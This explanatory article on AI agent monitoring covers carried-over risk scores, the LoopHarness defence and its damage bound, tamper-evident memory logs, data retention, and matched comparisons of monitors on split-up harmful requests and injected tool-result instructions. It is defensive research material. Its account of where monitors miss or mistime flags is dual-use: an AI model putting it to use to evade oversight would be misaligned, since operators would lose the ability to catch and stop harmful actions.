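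Resetting a monitor between runs can make it less accurate when the Markov assumption fails. Suppose an agent's Monday run summarizes a confidential file in half of all series of runs and a press release in the rest. Independently of the source, Tuesday's run emails the summary outside in half of all series. A monitor that resets between runs can catch every leak by flagging every such email, but it then also flags a third of the safe series. A monitor that carries over one bit recording whether Monday's source was confidential can catch every leak with no false alarms.

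### Risk scores that fade

An operator can also carry over a risk score. Let rᵢ be the strength of the evidence of an attack in run i. Wu and colleagues update the score Ξ after each run:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γ Ξᵢ₋₁)

With γ = 0, the score resets every time. With γ between 0 and 1, old evidence fades, and with γ = 1 it never fades. The monitor blocks a sensitive task while the score is at or above a threshold θ.

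Suppose a run produces evidence of 0.8, γ is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. If no further evidence appears, the score falls to 0.56 after one run and 0.392 after two, so the gate reopens after two runs. For evidence of strength ρ, the number of runs is

⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1

In this example, the fraction is 1.32, which rounds down to 1 and gives a total of 2. The result depends only on the strength of the evidence and the two settings, not on how long the series lasts or whether anyone has investigated. With slower decay (γ = 0.9), the gate would stay closed longer but would still reopen after five runs.

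Fading makes sense for evidence that goes stale, such as an unusual burst of activity, but less so for a fact such as "someone altered the agent's stored memory", which is just as true ten runs later. LoopHarness, the defence that Wu and colleagues built, normally lets the score fade. Once it detects a violation on a fixed list, such as memory tampering or a forged source, it permanently sets γ to 1, which stops the fading. A high score alone doesn't trigger this change.

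Wu and colleagues compared the three types of score by introducing evidence of 0.8, then letting one, two or four quiet runs pass before a task that the monitor should have blocked. The table shows how often the task went ahead, with 200 series per cell.

| Type of score | One quiet run | Two quiet runs | Four quiet runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets after each run | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decays with γ = 0.7 | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
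| Permanent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump from 0% to 97% occurs exactly where the formula predicts, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software behaves as designed. In matching harmless series, the agents completed 95.5–97.5% of the target tasks with every type of score. But those series contained no evidence of an attack for the permanent score to retain, so the comparison doesn't show how much a permanent score would interfere with harmless tasks when the evidence is mistaken.

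### How LoopHarness works

LoopHarness runs outside whatever defence protects the single run, and it keeps its own record across the series. It has five parts.

| Part | What it stores | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intake check | Rejected tasks and approvals | Admits tasks that fit the goal, and readmits a rejected task only with a newer approval |
| Risk score | The score and whether it has become permanent | Carries evidence of attacks from run to run |
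| Memory guard | A protected log | Checks the log before each run and gives the agent only recent, trusted entries |
| Arbiter | Recent conflicts between claims and evidence | Decides whether to accept a run's result and store it |
| Governor | Counts of risky actions | Restricts the agent as the score rises, and stops the series at set limits |

The score excludes an action's impact and a reviewer's uncertainty about the action. For example, an approved database deletion gets a closer review because its impact is high, but it doesn't restrict later runs because it isn't a sign of an attack.

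Wu and colleagues prove a limit on unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders. Let B be the governor's budget for risky actions, m the largest number of irreversible actions in one run, and δ the arbiter's minimum chance of catching a run with an unauthorised action that the written rules permit. The expected number of unauthorised actions is then at most

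B + m − 1 + m/δ

for a series of any length. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, that is 8.

The term B + m − 1 covers actions that break the written rules. Each one adds to a counter, and the governor stops the series once the counter reaches B. At the last check before the stop, the counter is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can follow before the next check. The count doesn't involve a language model, so this limit holds even if the arbiter's model is helping the attacker.

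The term m/δ accounts for actions that the written rules permit but the operator wouldn't. On average, the arbiter needs at most 1/δ runs containing such actions to catch one, and each run contains at most m irreversible actions.

The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, with at most m per run.
2. The arbiter's chance of catching such a run is at least δ after every possible history.
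3. Nothing can lower the counter, including a restart.

The second is the hardest to establish. In a test with 18 attack variants, LoopHarness stopped at least 51% of attempts in every variant. That minimum fell to 39% when the arbiter used the same model as the agent. Wu and colleagues don't treat these figures as estimates of δ, because the figures also include attempts that the written rules would catch. If δ were 0.1 in the example above, the limit would rise from 8 to 24.

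The bound also counts actions regardless of size, so one of the eight could be a very large payment. It doesn't depend on the permanent score, which limits how often a sensitive task can go ahead after a warning. The budget and the arbiter limit the damage.

### The headline result and its limits

The main test used 200 ordinary tasks from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark. In each of five kinds of attack, the final task looked harmless but violated one of LoopHarness's rules, for instance because the agent had already completed it. Of 1,000 attacks, 0.1% succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4–97.6% against the five alternatives, which included having no defence. In harmless series, agents completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4% without a defence.

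The size of this gap mostly reflects how Wu and colleagues built the test. LoopHarness has a part designed for each kind of attack, and the alternatives lacked the records needed to recognise most of them. When Wu and colleagues removed a part, the matching attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. They describe the test as a check of the controller's own rules, not an estimate of how well it would handle new attacks. They used a single random seed and one assignment of models to roles.

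A second test is fairer to the alternatives, because the runs contained evidence of the attack and the tasks had not been used for tuning. Over ten runs, 6.2% of attacks succeeded against the defence that reset after each run, and none against LoopHarness. Adding a decaying score to the resetting defence made no difference.

In a third test, the attacker tried only to make the risk score permanent. LoopHarness completed every task in 0.0% of series, while most of the alternatives did so in all of them. LoopHarness also recorded no forced halts, which are what bring in the operator, so it kept blocking work without alerting anyone. It has no procedure for lifting a permanent score. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a system needs an explicit, authenticated way to clear a flag within a defined scope.

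### Who may clear a flag

Microsoft has long given people's accounts a risk level that stays until an administrator dismisses it. An older Microsoft help page, *Dismiss user risk known issues*, explains that the level doesn't expire, because intruders often stay in a system for a long time before they step up an attack.

Microsoft now offers similar controls for AI agents. When an administrator chooses "confirm safe", this marks the alarm as a false positive, and the system avoids flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" closes the case, but the system can still flag similar activity later. A persistent safety record needs the same distinction, since approving one unusual email shouldn't approve all later ones.

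For user accounts, Microsoft also lets the system dismiss a risk after a remedy such as a secure password change. This is safer than waiting for the risk to expire, because the remedy addresses the cause. For an agent, the remedy might be to restore its memory from a verified copy. In LoopHarness, however, restoring the memory doesn't lower the governor's counters or the risk score.

As with the "release approved" field, the agent must not be able to clear a flag itself. The flag should also be narrow. If the agent reads a confidential file in 5% of runs, a permanent flag for the whole agent has a 95% chance of being on after 60 runs. Once it is on, the monitor blocks every external email. Labeling each file avoids this, as long as everything the agent carries over has a label. A manager can then release summary.txt and leave every other restriction in place.

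### Protecting the record from the agent

The agent must not have write access to the monitor's record, and the monitor should be able to detect tampering. LoopHarness attaches to each log entry a code computed from a secret key, the entry and the previous code. Anyone who changes, inserts or reorders entries without the key breaks the chain of codes. Checkpoints store the log's length and the counters, so the next check reveals a shortened log. Entries added since the last checkpoint, at most one run's worth, could still disappear unnoticed.

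The codes show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry is true. If the agent stores a planted instruction through the normal route, the instruction also gets a valid code. LoopHarness therefore also stores a trust level for each entry, which it can lower automatically but can raise only with a signed approval.

Removing a bad entry is difficult too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that planted content can spread and remain after cleanup, and identifies gaps in tracing where memories came from and in checking that deletion worked. If an agent has already summarised a planted note, deleting the note leaves the summary in place.

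### Retention and privacy

A record that spans runs can also become a long-term file on the people whose data the agent handles. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default, with separate controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a deployed example, though for chat users rather than agents. A model writes short factual notes when a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses the notes in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time. The notes are not used for general memory or personalisation.

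On tests with several conversations, OpenAI reports that safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These gains come from the notes and new training combined. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could affect how ChatGPT treats the person in later conversations.

Errors can be hard to correct when a safety score is kept longer than the text it was based on. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, so a score could remain for five years after the chat is deleted. According to Microsoft's help page, the same problem can occur with user accounts, whose risk level can remain after the details of the suspicious sign-ins have expired. A reviewer who cannot see what caused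 a flag then has to decide whether to clear it.

According to Data Protection Report (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests that organisations may need a separate system to monitor agents' logs and intervene if necessary. The law firm Burges Salmon advises organisations to assess the data protection risks before they deploy an agent, and to tell people what data it uses and how they can exercise their rights.

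The office agent's lasting record could be very small, containing only the label on summary.txt, the reason for the label, and the name of anyone who has released the file. The operator can keep the full transcripts separately, with tighter access and a shorter retention period, and delete the label once the file and every copy of it are gone. If someone disputes the label after the transcript has expired, a reviewer will have only the short reason to go on, so it should name the source document and the step at which the agent read it.

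## Comparing monitors that see different amounts of history

An operator can measure how much history helps by running the same monitor on the same recorded runs and changing only how much of each run it sees. Few published comparisons do this. Often the monitor that sees more history also has a better model, more detailed instructions or a looser alarm threshold, and any of these could explain why it performs better.

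### A matched comparison

Choosing a monitor for deployment takes a few more controls than the detection test:

1. Label each recorded run as safe or violating. In the violating runs, also mark the last step at which an alarm could still prevent the harm.
2. Give every monitor the same language model and instructions, and have them all judge at the same points in the run. Change only the steps they see.
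3. Match the monitors' false-positive rates on a separate set of safe runs, as in the detection test.
4. Include two baselines: a monitor that sees only the current step, and a rule that sees only the type of task.
5. Report each monitor's detection rate, the share of violations it flags in time, the tokens it reads and the delay before its alarms.

The task-type rule belongs in the comparison because, on Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, a rule that read no steps would have done about as well as their monitor.

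The instructions can't be identical, since a monitor with history has to be told what the earlier steps are for. A sentence such as "use the earlier steps only as context" does little harm to the comparison. But if one monitor gets a list of things to look for, the others should get it too, because instructions of that kind raised accuracy by about 25 points in one of Xu's experiments.

### How false alarms add up

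A monitor that judges every step has many chances to be wrong about a safe run. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 87% of safe 200-step runs. To keep that rate at 2%, it can flag only about 0.01% of safe steps. A monitor that reads the history at every 20th step makes only ten judgments per run, so it can flag 0.2% of them and still stay at 2%. The comparison should therefore match the monitors' false positive rates per run rather than per judgment.

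In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for errors in 237 written solutions to physics problems. The models read each solution once as a whole and once step by step, with the earlier steps visible. In the step-by-step version, where one flagged step was enough to flag the solution, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions and Claude Fable 5 flagged 3%. Average balanced accuracy was slightly lower step by step (61.4%) than for whole solutions (63.7%), but Yeadon and colleagues warn that the two methods differ in cost and in the information they provide.

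Errors within a run are rarely independent. If a project's files are full of words such as "exploit", a monitor may flag dozens of steps there and none elsewhere. The error rate per step is then a poor guide to the rate per run. If runs are 200 steps long, a monitor that flags 1% of safe steps could flag as few as 1% of safe runs, if it flags every step in those runs, or as many as 100%, if it flags two steps in every run. If the errors come in blocks of 20 steps, each run has in effect ten independent chances of a false alarm, and the monitor flags about 10% of safe runs.

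A false-positive rate of 0.01% per step keeps the rate per 200-step run at or below 2% however the errors are correlated, because 200 × 0.01% = 2%. But if the errors are strongly correlated, the alarm threshold that gives this per-step rate is stricter than necessary, and the monitor misses violations it could have caught with a looser one.

Setting the threshold on whole runs avoids the problem. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count at most one false alarm per run, however many steps would have triggered it. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score of any step crosses a fixed threshold. To set it, the operator collects n safe runs and chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

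(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of these runs that raise an alarm and ε is the target rate. With 500 safe runs and a target of 2%, up to nine may raise an alarm. With fewer than 49 runs, the condition fails even if none of them does. Errors within a run can be correlated in any way, but the runs must resemble the ones the monitor will see in use.

This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 2% on average over the sets of safe runs the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can still lead to a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which needs at least 149 safe runs to give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 2%, even if none of those runs raises an alarm.

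*E-valuator* (2025) presents a statistical test that combines the scores of successive steps. It notes that calibrating these scores, so that each is an accurate probability, has no direct implications for the share of good runs that raise an alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with two versions of that test on solutions to maths problems. On average, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The more complex tests detected at least as many wrong solutions, but much later. The better method therefore depends on whether the operator needs to stop a run or only to find out that it went wrong.

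### The current message against the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) comes close to a matched comparison. It tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of attack. In one, a user splits a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. In the other, the agent follows an instruction planted in a tool result. The benchmark also includes harmless runs and runs in which the agent refuses.

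A flag counts as timely if it falls within the harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords from the replies, logs in and, at message 68, sends stolen financial data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to 68, so a flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. The median window is ten messages long for split-up requests and two for injected instructions.

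The table shows three of the configurations, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The ranking score is the same measure used in the TRACES tests, where guessing scores 50%. For the other two columns, the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| Attack | What the monitor sees | What it rates | Ranking score | Detected | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-up request | Current message | Current action | 90.4% | 78.4% | 33.4% |
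| Split-up request | Whole conversation so far | Current action | 95.2% | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Split-up request | Whole conversation so far | Overall intent | 96.0% | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Injected instruction | Current message | Current action | 92.1% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Injected instruction | Whole conversation so far | Current action | 98.5% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Injected instruction | Whole conversation so far | Overall intent | 52.1% | – | – |

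Comparing the two monitors that rate the current action best shows what history adds, because they use the same model, have similar instructions and do the same task. Seeing the whole conversation raised the detection rate by 16 percentage points for split-up requests and by 18 for injected instructions. The current-message monitor still caught about four fifths of the attacks, probably because many of them include a step that looks harmful on its own, such as sending a phishing email.

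Pramod and colleagues repeated this comparison with eight other models. Seeing the whole conversation improved detection of split-up requests with all nine models. It also improved detection of injected instructions with all but the smallest, Qwen3.5 2B, whose detection rate fell from 59.1% to 46.3%. A very small model may therefore do better with less text.

The monitor that rated overall intent did barely better than chance on injected instructions, even though it saw the whole conversation. Every run in that part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the harmless runs in which the agent ignores it. The monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. It gave 63% of the harmless runs the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate down to 10%. The table therefore has no figures for it.

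### Why a good ranking can hide poor timing

For split-up requests, the monitor that rated overall intent had the highest ranking score and the worst timing. The ranking score uses only the highest suspicion score in each run, so it is the same whether that peak comes at the first message, during the attack or after the data has left.

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The intent monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores for the agent's own messages, the share of attacks it flagged in the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

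They also examined 21 of the early flags from three monitors. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, and two on steps that were already harmful. The remaining one had no harmful content before it. An operator might well welcome an alarm during preparation, so the share flagged in the window understates how useful these monitors are.

The timing results also depend on how the threshold is set. The table uses the best threshold for each measure, chosen on the test runs themselves. Pramod and colleagues also set thresholds in advance on separate harmless runs, repeating this for 500 random splits. For split-up requests, the share flagged in the window then averaged 32.7% for the current-message monitor and 26.0% for the monitor that rated the current action with the whole conversation in view. With Gemma, history therefore clearly improved detection of split-up requests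 but not the timing. For injected instructions, setting thresholds in advance made almost no difference.

A false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for many operators. At 2%, five of the six combinations in the table have no usable threshold, because more than 2% of harmless runs get the monitor's highest score. Runs in which the agent refuses also cause false alarms. Pramod and colleagues had the agent refuse at the point where it would first have done something harmful. On most models, the monitors that rated actions still flagged 28–48% of these runs because of messages before the refusal.

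Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the monitors little for the number of tokens it used. Across four types of instructions, it multiplied the output tokens by 38 to 113. The ranking score for split-up requests rose by 1 to 4 points with Gemma and fell slightly with Qwen3.6.

A single Gemma model wrote the agents' continuations and the simulated tool results, so real runs could give different figures. Language models also judged at which message the harm window opens for split-up requests. When a model from another developer checked 40 of these judgments, it chose exactly the same message in 27.

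The split-up requests come from DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks introduced in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, an ICLR 2026 paper. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The paper's monitors reread all of the user's requests each time a new one arrives. With carefully written instructions, a small model stopped 93% of the attacks and outperformed o3-mini and Llama Guard 4. The paper also reports 90% lower costs and 50% lower latency.

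According to Pramod and colleagues, however, this evaluation counts any flag up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor gets full credit even for flagging the first request. When they tried one of the paper's simplest prompts on their own transcripts, it detected 94.4% of the split-up requests at the 10% limit but flagged only 13.6% of them in the window. These prompts give the monitor the user's messages and the tool results but not the agent's replies, so it can't determine whether the agent complied.

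### Early and late alarms in coding runs

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studies when monitors flag violations in 9,429 artificial coding runs of up to 20 steps. Violations include actions such as sending secrets to an outside server or installing a hidden backdoor. The early intervention rate is the share of detected violations that the monitor first flags at the first harmful step or within the next three steps. A flag before the first harmful step gets no credit.

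The main test used 108 violating runs and 108 similar safe ones.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Patterns first, judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The text patterns caught most violations, but their timing was no better than flagging every run at a random step, which would give an early intervention rate of 24%. On average, their first flag came five steps too early, before the agent had done anything wrong. Combining them with the judge cut calls to the language model by about 74%, but the combination kept many of the patterns' false alarms and caught fewer violations than either monitor alone.

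Even the judge's 5.6% false-positive rate would be a problem where violations are rare. If one run in 100 contained a violation, only about 15% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

A separate experiment on 639 violating runs varied only how many earlier steps the judge saw. The fourth column gives the share of all violating runs that the judge flagged in time, calculated by multiplying the second and third columns.

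| Steps shown | Detection rate | Early intervention rate | Flagged in time | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 58% | 52% | 30% | 510 ms |
| Current and 3 before | 60% | 56% | 34% | 620 ms |
| Current and 5 before | 62% | 59% | 37% | 710 ms |
| All steps so far | 60% | 55% | 33% | 850 ms |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that five earlier steps are best and that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal. But the differences are small, and the paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for each row, so some of the gain could come from flagging more runs of every kind. With five earlier steps, the judge flagged 36.4% of the safe runs in this set, far more than in the main test. The runs averaged fewer than 13 steps, so the experiment can't show whether a five-step window would be enough for a 200-step run.

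### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An operator who learns that a run broke a rule still has to find where in the run it happened. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests this task on 596 runs averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks the agent in these runs. In a typical case, the agent skips a check and sends private notes to the wrong contact.

Models were fairly good at deciding whether a whole run was risky. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of 80.3 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for trained human evaluators. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of answers that are correct, and is averaged here over safe and risky runs.

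In the hardest task, the model had to locate each risky step to within three steps and identify its error type from 12 options. The best model score was 36.7 in the main comparison and 37.9 in tests that varied how much the models reasoned, while the human evaluators scored 73.2. When the error type didn't count, the best models scored about 60 and the humans scored 89.6. Even this test is lenient, because a margin of three steps on either side covers seven steps, and the average run has 24.

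Another of their tests is more relevant to a monitor that has to act during a run. Wang, Hou and colleagues cut each risky run off right after its first risky action and mixed these with an equal number of harmless beginnings. The best score was 64.4, and the models mostly erred by classifying risky beginnings as safe. The mix of safe and risky cases also changed, so the drop from 80.3 doesn't precisely measure how much harder this test is. But a high score on finished runs is poor evidence that a monitor can stop an agent in time.

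### A worked choice for 200-step coding runs

Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding tasks a month, each with 200 steps of 2,500 tokens. All the violation and detection figures in this example are invented. In 100 of the runs, the agent breaks a rule:

- In 40, a single step shows the violation, such as a command that deletes the production database.
- In 40, the violation depends on an earlier fact that the designer foresaw. For example, the agent uploads a file after copying a password into it.
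- In 20, it depends on a combination of steps that nobody foresaw.

The company compares four monitors and sets each to flag 2% of safe runs, or 198 of 9,900. The task-type rule flags a run before it starts if it has access to production systems. The current-step check reads only the current step. The compact-state monitor adds a few markers to that check, such as "this file contains a password". The full-history monitor reads the whole transcript after every 20th step.

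| Monitor | Single-step violations caught | Foreseen combinations caught | Unforeseen combinations caught | Missed | Caught before the harm | Tokens per run | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type only | 6 | 6 | 3 | 85 | 15 | 0 | None |
| Current step | 36 | 4 | 1 | 59 | 41 | 0.5 million | None |
| Compact state | 35 | 34 | 1 | 30 | 70 | 0.52 million | None |
| Full history, every 20th step | 32 | 28 | 12 | 28 | 0 | 2.75 million | 9.5 steps |

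The compact state catches one fewer single-step violation than the current-step check, because its flags use up part of the 2% allowance for false alarms. The full-history monitor misses some violations that the compact state catches, since language models can overlook evidence in long transcripts.

The full-history monitor catches 72 violations and the compact state catches 70, but the full-history monitor finds all of its violations after the fact and reads more than five times as many tokens. The compact state catches its 70 before they do any harm, so it is the better choice when the harm can't be undone, as with a leaked password. If most violations were bad commits that were easy to revert, a ten-step delay would matter much less. If most came from combinations nobody had foreseen, the full-history monitor would catch far more of them than the compact state.

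All four monitors produce more false alarms than real ones. With the compact state, staff would review 268 alarms a month, and 70 of them (26%) would be real. If the company had instead set the current-step check to flag 1% of safe steps, the check would flag about 8,600 safe runs a month, assuming independent errors.

The company could also use the compact-state monitor to block actions and the full-history monitor to check for violations the first one missed. To keep false alarms at or below 2% in total, each could flag 1% of safe runs. Suppose the compact-state monitor then stops 66 violations and the full-history monitor finds 16 of the other 34. The number missed falls from 30 to 18. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5, with caching, the extra reading costs $2.95 per run, or $29,500 a month, which is about $2,500 for each of the 12 additional violations found. A cheaper model would lower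 the cost but might find fewer violations.

Stopping bad runs early can offset some of the compute used for monitoring. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that reads coding runs in progress and stops those it predicts will fail. It saved 34% of the tokens, but its false-positive rate was 13.6%, almost seven times the limit in this example.

Before choosing, the company would have to replace the invented detection rates with measured ones. A month of runs containing 100 violations would be enough to show that the compact-state monitor catches more than the current-step check, but it would be far too small a sample to distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 72%.
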